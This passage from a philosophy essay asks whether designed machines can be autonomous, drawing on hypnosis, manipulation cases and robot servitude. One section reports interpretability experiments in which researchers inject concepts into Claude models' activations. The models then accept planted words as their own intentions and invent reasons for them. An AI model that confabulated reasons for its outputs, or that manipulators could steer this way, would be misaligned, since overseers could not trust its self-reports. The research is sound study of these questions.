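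Hypnotised people typically report that their actions feel involuntary. For example, an arm seems to rise by itself. *Automatic Minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025), a review of other researchers' work, describes brain-imaging findings that may help to explain this. During hypnotic responses, the supplementary motor area, which is important for voluntary action, is less active than usual, while the primary motor cortex, which drives the movement, is strongly active. The review also describes Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner's "cold control" theory. According to this theory, a hypnotised person forms an intention, such as to raise her arm, and carries it out normally, but is not aware of having the intention.

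If the theory is right, a hypnotised person is almost the reverse of Beth. Beth feels that her long days are entirely her own choice, although somebody else installed the values behind them. The hypnotised woman still has her own values and has formed an intention to go along with the suggestion, but her arm seems to her to rise by itself. A sense of ownership is therefore a poor guide to self-government, whether it is present or absent. The vacuum robot has no such mismatch, because it has no feeling either way about whether its turns are its own.

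People can also give false reasons for what they do after hypnosis. In 1889, the psychiatrist Albert Moll described telling a hypnotised man that after waking he would take a flowerpot from the window, wrap it in a cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and when Moll asked why, he said that the plant had looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with himself for having such a bright idea. This is only an anecdote, and the man may have been playing along. But if he was sincere, he had a sensible reason for every step, and none of those reasons caused his actions. The robot that picks excuses at random would also give reasons that didn't cause its actions, but the man made his fit the facts and apparently believed them.

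### Comparing hypnosis with language models

Riva and colleagues use such findings to draw three parallels between hypnotised people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Both produce fluent behaviour by automatic association instead of deliberation. Both monitor themselves poorly, so a hypnotised person may confidently report false memories and a model may produce falsehoods in an equally confident tone. Both also depend heavily on the immediate context, so a hypnotist's suggestion or a clever prompt can override their existing knowledge. The review concludes that both can have "functional agency", the capacity for complex, goal-directed behaviour, without "subjective agency", the awareness of intending an action and owning it.

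The evidence for automaticity is mixed. Riva and colleagues cite the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People read the word automatically, which interferes with naming the ink colour, and one study found that it interfered more under hypnosis. But in 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible people that the words would look like meaningless symbols, and the interference fell sharply. So a suggestion can also weaken an automatic process. The review's statement that suggestions can override moral and personal goals also needs qualifying, given how Orne and Evans's pretenders behaved.

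A larger difficulty is that the thermostat fits all three parallels better than any language model does. It responds automatically, never monitors itself and depends almost entirely on the present temperature, so these features aren't enough to make something like a hypnotised mind. To explain the parallels, the review uses Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's model of the mind, in which one process automatically selects which routine runs and a supervisor steps in when the situation is new or difficult. The vacuum robot's ranked list of rules is an example of the automatic process. But the robot never had a supervisor, whereas a hypnotised person has one that is impaired, according to the review.

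The review groups the two conditions together as the "suppression or absence" of monitoring, but the difference between them is crucial for autonomy. A hypnotised person can wake up, remember what she did and be annoyed about it. The robot has no corresponding state to return to. Riva and colleagues acknowledge a similar difference when they list the limits of their comparison. They write that a hypnotised person still has experiences, emotions, a sense of self and a lifetime of memories, and they think a language model has none of these.

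### Planting an intention

Moll's subject accepted an action that somebody else had planted and then made up a reason for it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes something similar in experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, which he first reported in 2025. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied, correctly, that it had been an accident.

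In other trials Lindsey also changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He found the pattern of activations that goes with the concept of bread and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model now often accepted the word as intended and invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word significantly less often when Lindsey planted the matching concept at layers just past the middle of the network. Planting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did planting the matching concept after the inserted word. The effect depended on timing, which suggests that the model was using a record of what it had been about to say.

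*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports the reverse result in another model. The researchers let the model choose its own answer to an open question, and it correctly reported that nobody had inserted the answer. When they replaced its stored processing of the question with a version that pointed to a different topic, such as haggis, the model classed its own answer as inserted. Together, the two experiments indicate that these models can mistake their own output for inserted text, or inserted text for their own output, depending on a stored state that someone else can change.

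Lindsey's often-quoted success rate of about 20% comes from a different task, in which he told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept at that rate with the best settings, and it never claimed to notice one when there was none. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and he does not claim to have shown that the model represents its own states as such. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates describe older models.

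Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly concerned this detection task and gives reasons for caution about what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models could often detect that something was odd without identifying what it was. One, Qwen, detected injections in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple".

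In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether the models were detecting interference with their activations or just anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed Lindsey's version of the test often reported these trials as injected thoughts. Even when they could answer that the prompt was responsible, the models could not reliably distinguish prompted thoughts from injected ones. Singh and colleagues conclude only that passing the original test does not establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

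The reports also depend on wording and training. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a model's probability of reporting a real injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a text on how such introspection might work, while false alarms stayed below 1%. Signs of detection were present in the later layers but faded in the last few, before the model answered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Riva, in an article for the news service 360info, compares the weak self-monitoring in Anthropic's experiments to a "hidden observer", a part of a hypnotised person that seems to follow what is happening without being able to intervene. The fading signal in *Latent Introspection* need not support this comparison,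 because later layers can suppress a signal whether or not it belongs to an observer.

### The same tricks in a few lines of code

A simple machine can reproduce much of this. Suppose the vacuum robot writes the name of each action in a log just before performing it. If someone steers it by remote control, the action does not match the log, and the robot displays "I did not mean to do that". If a technician first writes "turn left" in the log and then steers the robot left, it displays "I meant to do that". If the robot also had a list of stock reasons, it could add that it turned because it had noticed some dirt.

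A simple machine can also reproduce the detection task. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could report tampering whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold, without monitoring the system's state as such. The grid learner's numbers cannot exceed 10 while its highest reward is 10, so a programmer could add the line "If any number is above 10, display 'Someone has altered my numbers'". This rule would detect a technician changing a number to 12, but not to 9. It would also give a false alarm if the designer raised the reward for the corner to 15. The next time the learner reached the corner, ordinary learning would change the number for its last move to 10 + 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 12.5. The models that mistook a prompt for an injected thought made a similar error.

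Nobody would say that the log gives the robot ownership of its turns, so a language model's "I meant to say that" cannot establish ownership by itself either, even when the report depends on a stored intention. The experiments on large models therefore give us no reason to think that simple machines endorse what they do. The models' failures don't count against simple machines either, because simple machines make no claims about what they meant to do. And since we can read everything the robot stores, experiments on a language model will not reveal a hidden standpoint in the robot.

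A system's size may affect how easily a planted motive lasts. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model accepted "bread" as intended, gave a reason, and then backed away from the reason because it was too strange. The planted concept had to fit with the sentence on the page and with whatever else the model had stored about why people think of bread. It is unclear whether this was self-assessment or just another pattern learned from human writing. But a manipulator who wants a planted motive to last in such a system may have to change much else too, as the brainwashers had to remove Beth's competing values. The vacuum robot would accept any log entry, because it stores nothing that could make one look strange.

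## Does being designed rule out autonomy?

A machine has no earlier values for its designer to erase, whereas Beth's brainwashers erased hers. Some philosophers think designing a machine is still too much like manipulating a person. If they are right, no amount of memory, reflection or even consciousness could make a machine autonomous, because the problem would be where its goals came from.

### A goal the machine cannot get rid of

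Arguments against robot responsibility usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as the capacity to suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers can always reply that they will build it into the next generation. They therefore grant robots every capacity a moral agent could need, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on their own values, and argue that the robots might still not be autonomous. Their argument has roughly these steps:

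1. A robot needs some built-in pro-attitude, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to do or learn anything.
2. The robot cannot shed this attitude.
3. Others put the attitude there, and the robot did not arrange for them to do so.
4. An attitude that an agent acquired in this way and cannot shed is compelled.
5. A compelled attitude is not authentically the agent's own.
6. So the robot does not hold its built-in attitude autonomously, which undermines its responsibility for whatever it does because of that attitude.

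The idea of compulsion comes from Mele. To shed an attitude is to get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and an agent cannot do this if her own psychology stops her from taking any step that would make it possible. The third premise allows for compulsion that people arrange for themselves. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes cannot shed the disgust, but it may still be her own. Mele holds that a creator who gives an agent its first values bypasses nothing, but he thinks we can reasonably call those values compelled if the agent cannot shed them.

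The grid learner fits the argument well, because its designer chose its rewards and it cannot change them. Hakli and Mäkelä say that learning makes no difference, because a programmed attitude guides whatever the robot learns.

It may seem that the learner is stuck with its reward only because nobody gave it a way to change it. Suppose we give the map learner a button that sets the corner's reward to 0, and its map includes what the button does. Four moves from the corner, going up is worth 4.58. If the program presses the button instead, it loses a point, still has to walk to the corner to end the run, and gets nothing there. The walk is now worth −2.71, so pressing the button is worth

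−1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44

The program doesn't press the button that would let it drop its goal, because it can evaluate that choice only by the goal itself. The reasoning robot could drop its goal for the rug because it ranked a clean house higher, but it has no higher goal that would give it a similar reason to drop its top one.

One weak point is the claim that a reward is a pro-attitude. As we saw when the corner's reward turned negative, the original grid learner chooses its moves using its stored numbers, not the reward itself. The reward is more like a parent's praise for a child's piano practice than like the love of playing that the child has as an adult. The stored numbers are a better candidate for the learner's attitudes. They do change, but the learner has no control over how the update rule changes them, so it still has no control over what it favours.

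The argument doesn't matter much for simple machines. Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots a mind and then object to its history, but the grid learner controls none of its attitudes, and it still wouldn't if it had come together by accident. The argument matters more for deciding whether extra capacities could ever make a machine autonomous.

### Genes and upbringing

People do not choose their genes or their parents either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but reply that whether an outside cause undermines autonomy depends on the kind of cause. They think programming is closer to manipulation than to the way people normally acquire their characters.

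They also concede that the source of compulsion need not be an agent, which makes their reply harder to defend. If a process without intentions can compel, then natural selection compels everyone, since it gave infants an aversion to pain that they did not choose and mostly cannot get rid of. If only agents can compel, then natural selection does not compel people, but we need to know why a goal intended by a designer is less the machine's own than the same goal produced by accident.

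A better reply is that people can later shed values that others instilled in them. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine the son of a tyrannical soldier who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a crisis gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Bales makes the related point that people arguably cannot shed their desires for food and warmth, but have many other desires that they can shed or that developed later in legitimate ways. On this view, a compelled desire is a serious threat to autonomy only if most of the agent's other desires depend on it. The grid learner meets this condition, because everything it favours depends on its reward.

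But then the problem is no longer that the machine was designed. A designer could give a machine many goals and the ability to revise most of them in light of the others, and that machine would resemble the soldier's son. Hakli and Mäkelä even grant that their robots can adopt the values that reasons best support, so it is unclear why these robots could not revise a built-in goal. They might always rely on some standard that the designer installed, but the mercenary's unease presumably also relied on something he had not chosen. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is true of the grid learner but need not be true of every machine.

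### Professor Plum and Ernie

One of the main arguments for incompatibilism starts from manipulation in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. De Marco and Cyr (2024) give its general form in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. The first premise is that a manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible. The second is that this agent does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The conclusion is that such a person is not free or responsible either.

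Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each of them, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone called White. He also meets the usual conditions of those who think freedom and determinism are compatible, since he responds to reasons and his decision fits his higher-order attitudes. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes. We can give the grid learner a similar series of origins for one of its moves:

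| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Why the learner goes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists stimulate his brain just before he decides | A technician changes a stored number just before the move |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A technician set all 64 numbers before the first run |
| 3 | He grew up in a selfish society | The program learned from a reward that somebody chose |
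| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him that way | The program learned from a reward that a memory fault happened to produce |

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects whether Plum is responsible, so if he is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in the fourth.

The learner's cases are not surprising in the same way, because few people thought the learner governed itself in the fourth case to begin with. But they do help explain why a machine this simple lacks autonomy. The learner seems no more autonomous in the fourth case, where nobody designed its goal, than in the third, so being designed is probably not the main reason.

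Mele's zygote argument is closer to engineering. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of a deterministic world and its exact state, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote that grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally and does what he judges best, which brings about the event. Many people feel that Ernie is not responsible. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way.

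Most engineers, unlike Diana, cannot foresee what their machines will do. The vacuum robot's designer, for example, has never seen the owner's chairs. But a programmer could play Diana's part with the grid learner. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so a program with the same seed on the same board will always make the same moves. Suppose one programmer tries different seeds until she finds that seed 17 puts the learner in the bottom right-hand corner after its thousandth move, as she wanted. Another programmer takes the seed from the computer's clock and happens to get 17, so the two programs will make the same moves for as long as they run.

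The first program does not seem to govern itself any less than the second. This counts slightly against the idea that a designer's foresight is what threatens autonomy, but it is not decisive, because people's reaction to Ernie may depend on his having a mind that could have been under his own control.

### Is the designed agent free after all?

Some philosophers accept that Ernie and even Plum are free and responsible. Frankfurt's view implies this, because it sets no historical condition on autonomy. Michael McKenna, as De Marco and Cyr explain, reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with the fourth case, where someone with an open mind should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ, she should stay undecided about each earlier case, back to the first. Reports from some new parents and religious converts also support this reply. They describe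 changing radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible for what they do.

McKenna's reversal seems fair, since showing that two cases are alike does not show which one to judge first. But it only leaves the question undecided. McKenna also thinks that people manipulated in mid-life can be responsible for what they do afterwards but, unlike other people, not for the characters they act from. A designed agent might be in a similar position at first, governing its actions without having shaped the values behind them.

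Fischer suggests that our intuitions about manipulated agents concern their autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. If so, Ernie could deserve blame for what he did without having governed himself. On this view, showing that a designed agent is responsible would not show that it is autonomous, though it would for those who, like Hakli and Mäkelä, think responsibility requires autonomy.

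Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend a kind of blame that seems to require even less. They describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night a man is lying in a narrow lane, and Travis runs him over because turning around would take time and nobody is watching. It is fitting to call Travis ruthless. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, has the same goal and does the same thing for the same reason. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber can be blameworthy too, in the sense that its conduct expresses a lack of good will, which they explain as a lack of certain desires for what is right or good.

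This may be correct, but it doesn't show whether Tesber governs itself, which is a separate question from what its actions express about it. Travis's conduct would still be ruthless if a captor had drilled his indifference into him, but we might doubt that he was running his own life.

The creator's guilt may also distort our judgement of Ernie. *Mele's Digital Zygote* asks what the developers of neural networks are responsible for, drawing on the intuition that Diana is the one to blame. But Ernie may be to blame even if Diana is, since two people can be to blame for the same thing. Mele suggested imagining Diana as stark raving mad, so that she isn't responsible. Anyone who still thinks Ernie isn't responsible must then have some other reason.

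### Looking for a difference

Other philosophers agree that manipulated agents are not responsible but think that ordinary people differ from them in some relevant way. Beth differs from ordinary people because her capacities were bypassed. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that this cannot explain Ernie's case, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

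Another proposal is that Ernie is less than fully responsible because another agent manipulated him. This distinguishes him from Bernie, but it does not cover cases without a manipulator, such as the imagined lightning strike that changed Beth's values. De Marco and Cyr describe a more general worry that, whatever condition a philosopher says the victim fails to meet, someone can probably invent a new victim who meets it.

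De Marco and Cyr adapt another of Mele's examples to show manipulation without determinism. Manipulators give a gentle woman called Paru a killer's values. She dislikes both of her twin neighbours, and until the last moment it is undetermined whether she will kill one, kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and most people would probably still excuse her. So manipulation itself, and not just determinism, seems to be a reason to excuse someone.

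We could make the grid learner indeterministic too, by taking its random moves from radioactive decay instead of a formula. This would give it no more control over those moves, as critics of incompatibilism would expect, and its reward would stay where the designer put it. Incompatibilists who believe that people sometimes act freely require more than chance, but a designed agent might in principle meet their conditions. De Marco and Cyr note that it is hard to invent an agent who meets these conditions yet seems to lack responsibility merely because somebody created him. So incompatibilists can deny autonomy to all deterministic machines without denying it to all designed ones.

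### Agents without a past

Mele's account of compulsion supports Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, but he does not think that every agent who starts life with ready-made values lacks autonomy. In 1995 he imagined Athena, who comes into existence by magic with many beliefs, desires and values, and who can shed any of them. Mele (2025) returns to her case in *Moral Responsibility*. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously from her first moment and be responsible for her first action. He does not claim that she is possible. On Davidson's view, she would have no thoughts at all because of how she came to exist.

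Mele's "minutelings" avoid that problem. In this thought experiment, scientists keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years and then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The minuteling wakes up, faces a moral decision and lives for no more than a minute. Mele is undecided about whether it is responsible for what it decides. The copied grid learner is a little like a minuteling, because its numbers come from another machine's trials on the same kind of board. If a lightning strike had produced the same 64 numbers, the machine would be more like Athena.

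These cases bear on what a historical condition should require. A positive condition says that the agent must have a past of a certain kind, whereas a negative condition says only that it must not have one. Mele prefers a negative condition. According to his main proposal, someone is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

- For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
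- He was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent, reversed them.
- Nothing left of his old values could help him to act differently.

A newly built robot has no earlier values, so this proposal gives no reason to deny its autonomy. But the proposal does not show that the robot is autonomous, because it describes only one way of failing to be responsible.

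Mele points out that the simplest positive condition, that the agent must have acted before, adds very little. The copied learner would meet this condition after moving one square, and one move cannot determine whether it is autonomous.

Fischer and Ravizza's positive condition is more demanding, since it requires an agent's view of itself as a fair target for praise and blame to be based on evidence. Mele tests it with Phil, a kind man who has long believed that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the belief that he does deserve them. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because the belief came from surgery. If Mele is right, a designer could install this part of a machine's view of itself, so the machine would not need years of praise and scolding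 to acquire it.

### What designers would have to do

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen counts an agent as designed only if someone intentionally gave it a function that explains much of what it does. Changing one gene to protect a child from cancer does not count as designing her, because the change explains very little of her behaviour. Dog breeders may have designed dogs, though he calls this a borderline case. Artificial systems are clearly designed, since their only function is the one their engineers gave them. He concludes that designed systems generally lack autonomy, but that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents.

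Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues more directly against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers have replied to cases like Ernie's in several ways, and he thinks each reply allows for responsible designed agents, though some constrain the designer much more than others. The table applies this idea to the positions above, using the grid learner as the test case.

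| If autonomy depends on | The designer must | The grid learner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's present organisation | Give it the right capacities | Lacks most of them |
| Freedom from compelled attitudes | Let it revise its built-in goals | Cannot revise its reward |
| Freedom from another agent's plan | Avoid planning its particular actions | Passes, unless the designer picked the seed |
| The absence of determinism | Leave it choices that are open and under its control | Has at most random moves |

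The first constraint is the mildest in principle, because a designer could install the capacities however she liked. The second is harder to meet, because engineers usually want a machine to keep the goal they gave it. The third is easy for ordinary engineers to meet, which suggests that it cannot be enough for autonomy.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks the amount of design matters. He argues that designers settle in advance the beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices, and that this excuses the machine much as covert manipulation excuses a person. Companies have designers too, but he thinks their human members supply the freedom that the design would otherwise take away. He concedes that a machine's design might one day be so abstract and general that its influence falls below some threshold, and that the machine might then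 have enough freedom to be responsible.

The grid learner shows why it is not enough for a design to leave choices open. To get from the bottom left-hand corner to the top right, the learner has to go up three times and right three times. It can do this in 20 different orders, all of which earn the same reward, and the designer did not specify one. But the learner's early random moves and the way the program handles ties determine which route it settles on. A less specific design allows for self-government only if something of the agent's own can make the choices left open.

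A designer could leave much more open by writing a short program that picks up goals from years of living with a family. It would then have something besides chance to draw on, but it would also have stored far more than anyone could write out on two pages. If weak design is a way to become autonomous, a machine that took it would probably stop being simple before it got there. (Self-organising machines may offer another way out of a designer's control.)

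### Machines built to want to serve

Designers mostly build machines to be useful, so they choose goals that serve someone other than the machine. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends doing this even with machines as intelligent as people. He imagines a robot that finds the smell of fresh laundry immensely rewarding and arrives at your house hoping to do some washing. He compares it with a retriever, which loves to fetch because people bred it to. He thinks that if we could make the dog far more intelligent without changing its love of fetching, letting it fetch still would not be obviously wrong. His defence covers only robots that want to serve from the start. In his view, it is clearly wrong to change an existing person into a willing servant against her will.

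Petersen argues to Kantians that if the laundry robot is capable of autonomy, we respect its autonomy by letting it pursue its goal, and if it is not, having it do the laundry wrongs it no more than it wrongs a washing machine. The claim about robots without autonomy is convincing for simple machines. The claim about autonomous robots assumes that a robot can be autonomous even though its maker chose its desires, which Hakli and Mäkelä dispute. Petersen also considers the worry that a life of laundry contains less autonomy than a life with a wider range of ends. He replies that a robot made with wider ends would be a different individual, so nobody gets a worse life than they would otherwise have had. But a robot could have no complaint about how it was made and still not govern itself.

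Bales argues that willing servitude impairs autonomy. The servants he describes are about as sophisticated as people, enjoy their work and are free to leave, but they have no desires unrelated to serving. They want to vacuum, for example, because somebody wants a clean room. He compares them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see, though even she has some wishes of her own. Bales thinks that having no such wishes shows a lack of self-respect, and that creating such a being fails to respect its agency. He also argues that the desire to serve is compelled in Mele's sense, because the servants want nothing that could lead them to give it up.

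Bales doubts that he would be any less autonomous if a god had designed him, and he suspects that a creator can preserve a being's autonomy by choosing its goals for its own good and leaving it substantial freedom in how to pursue them. According to Bales, Maciej Musiał holds the stricter view that intentionally choosing a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. On that view, even Bales's benevolent creator would impair the autonomy of the being it designs. The view also makes the creator's intention decisive, and the two programs with seed 17 gave us some reason to doubt that it is.

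In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) accepts that building willing servants may well be immoral, but argues that the law should generally allow it, except perhaps when the servility is extreme. He had earlier objected that the programmers would display the vice of manipulativeness. He now compares two ways a professor might steer a student into philosophy. In the first, the professor slips her a mind-control pill that overrides values she already has. In the second, the professor meets her in her first year, when she has no plans, and gradually instils a love of the subject. Chomanski thinks that programming a new mind is more like the second case, because the mind has no earlier values to override. That may be a good reason not to punish the programmers, but the absence of earlier values does not make the new ones the machine's own.

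Chomanski's servants can overcome their desire to serve, though only with great effort. This may not be enough to answer Hakli and Mäkelä, because a servant could resist a desire without being able to get rid of it. A hunger striker can refuse food for weeks and still want to eat. But if a servant could refuse an order because it cared about something else, it would be less servile than the servants Bales describes.

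Bales's argument about self-respect does not carry over to simple machines. The vacuum robot cannot appreciate the value of anything, so not appreciating the value of its own agency is not a failure of self-respect, and its designer did not insult it by building it to clean. Bales says something similar about labradors, which have less sophisticated agency than people and so call for a different kind of respect. Labradors also have many desires that do not depend on what people want.

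The question of whether a machine's goals depend on somebody else's wishes does carry over. We can test this by changing the wishes. If the owner stops caring about clean floors, the vacuum robot keeps cleaning until someone switches it off. A robot with the single rule "Do whatever the owner's phone requests" would stop as soon as the requests did. In this respect the vacuum robot is less servile than Bales's servants, although its designer chose its goal just as deliberately.

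But this is a weak kind of independence. The robot keeps cleaning only because its rules never mention the owner, and it has no view of its own about clean floors. A programmer could add a rule that made it refuse every third request. The robot would then be less obedient, but it would still have no reasons of its own for refusing.

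## Is it enough that behaviour comes from within the machine?

The vacuum robot keeps cleaning after its owner has stopped caring, because its own rules and sensors determine what it does. But a movement can start inside an agent without the agent controlling it. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) retells an example by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde about people with Parkinson's disease, whose tremors start in their own bodies but are not something they do. So an inner source can count towards self-government only if it is the right kind of source.

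### Degrees of control

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, noticed that people have two opposing intuitions about autonomy. One is that a creature is less autonomous if its surroundings determine what it does, as when an ant's winding path only reflects the obstacles in its way. The other is that a creature carrying out a plan somebody prepared in advance is a mere puppet. Many robot builders had come to share the second intuition, partly because robots that planned their movements ahead of time kept getting stuck on details nobody had foreseen.

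Boden thought both intuitions were partly right, because autonomy comes in degrees and has several dimensions. She asked how far a creature's own past shapes its responses, so that the present surroundings alone do not settle them. She also asked how far it generated the mechanisms that control it, and how far it can reflect on those mechanisms or selectively modify them in light of wider concerns. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, pictures these dimensions as the axes of an "autonomy space" in which every machine has a position. The three machines would come out roughly like this:

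| Dimension | Thermostat | Vacuum robot | Grid learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped by its own past | Slightly, through one stored value | Hardly, through a five-second timer | Strongly, through 64 learned numbers |
| Generates its own mechanisms | No | No | Partly, since it finds its own route |
| Reflects on or modifies them | No | No | Changes its numbers by a fixed rule |

The first dimension depends on a machine's history, so the copied grid learner would start at zero on it. Boden used the second dimension, which sounds similar, for order that emerges without anyone having put it into the design. The vacuum robot is a small example, because its wall-following rule can take it all the way round a kitchen island although it has no rule about islands. Boden's examples include simulated insects whose "brains" evolved by random variation and selection. If an insect did not need its whiskers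 for the task, its brain could lose the connections to them, and the eyes could take over the spare units.

A program that evolves its own rules in this way also modifies itself selectively. But Boden doubted that this was the kind of self-modification that matters most to people, because it copies biological evolution, not conscious reflection. She thought old-fashioned planning programs, in which one level works on another, were a better model of reflection than any artificial insect. The two-level robot has this structure, but it gave us little reason to think that a second level amounts to reflection.

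Wheeler finds Boden's account useful but incomplete. He asks what kind of autonomy an artificial superintelligence would need before we should fear that it will pursue its own aims. Such a machine would have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. A machine could have an unusual past, emergent mechanisms and some ability to modify itself, and still have no view about what to do with its existence.

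Requiring a life-plan for autonomy may be too demanding even for people. Someone who lives from one season to the next, taking whatever work appeals to her, seems to run her own life without a plan. But she can still come to see that some kind of work is not worth doing, so she meets the weaker requirement that an autonomous agent be able to revise its view of what is worth doing.

Wheeler suggests a way to make the demand more manageable. We can ask whether a machine could adopt new pro-attitudes in response to evidence, perhaps by Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities. Suppose the vacuum robot gives a probability of 0.5 to "mornings are a good time to clean". It expects a complaint after 10% of morning cleans if this is true and after 40% if it is false. After one complaint, the probability falls to

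(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

The robot could then switch to evenings without further instructions. But it treats complaints as evidence about what is good only because the designer wrote those two percentages. Wheeler leaves open what would make a life-plan the agent's own, and he thinks answering that question requires an account of the self.

### Order without an organiser

Boden's main example of emergence is a computer model of a flock of birds that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules:

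1. Keep a minimum distance from other objects, including other boids.
2. Match the average velocity of the boids nearby.
3. Move towards the centre of the boids nearby.

If a boid is flying at 12 metres per second and its neighbours average 9, the second rule slows it down. Since its neighbours are adjusting to it as well, differences in speed and direction shrink, and the group starts to move as one. When the flock meets a tower, the first rule sends some boids to the left and others to the right. Once they are past it, the third rule draws together any that are still close enough to count as neighbours. The flock divides and closes up again, although no boid has a representation of the flock as a whole.

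The fact that no outsider and no single boid directs the flock does not show that the flock directs itself. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement often sort themselves into lanes, but the crowd has not decided to form lanes and could not decide against it. Wheeler argues that self-organisation cannot be sufficient for an agent's autonomy, because it is found in slime moulds and even in some chemical reactions. The individual boids have no better claim to autonomy, because Reynolds wrote all three of their rules.

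Boden does suggest that a flock could have more influence on its members if they could perceive it as a whole. Their rules could then refer to the flock, and further patterns might emerge from those rules. She thinks the more layers of such patterns a system has, the less directly its surroundings control it. But a boid with the rule "If the flock is splitting, follow the larger part" would just be following one more rule.

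In the late 1940s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change its own settings, which the boids cannot do. It had four linked units, each with a needle, and the position of each needle affected the others through electric currents. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, which changed how that unit responded to the currents. The four units together had 390,625 possible combinations of settings, and the machine kept stepping until it happened to reach one that kept all the needles near the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection and the needles swung away from the centre again, the machine searched for a new combination.

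To illustrate the principle with a single imaginary unit, suppose its needle is 4 millimetres from the centre, and at each step the unit multiplies this distance by a stored number. The number is 1.5 at first. Whenever the needle hits a stop, 10 millimetres from the centre on either side, the unit replaces the number with the next one in the list 1.5, −2, 0.5. With 1.5, the needle moves to 6, then 9, and then hits the stop. With −2, it swings to the opposite stop. With 0.5, it moves to −5, −2.5, −1.25 and on towards the centre, so the unit keeps this number.

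On a generous reading, the homeostat does well on all of Boden's dimensions. Its present settings resulted from its own failures, nobody chose the combination it ended up with, and it altered the mechanism that controlled it. It could also deal with faults that Ashby had not individually planned for. But it searched blindly. It left a setting when a needle went too far, without comparing that setting with the next one, and it kept the first combination that worked even if a better one was a few steps away. Ashby had also decided that the needles should stay near the centre, and the homeostat had no way to question that goal.

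### Making oneself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela looked for autonomy in how living things keep themselves in existence, a process they called autopoiesis, or self-production. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The bacterium therefore produces its own parts and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings.

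In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) define autonomy more broadly, so that something could have it without being alive. An autonomous system, on their definition, consists of several processes that together generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on at least one of the others, and "precarious" means that any of them would tend to run down without the rest of the network.

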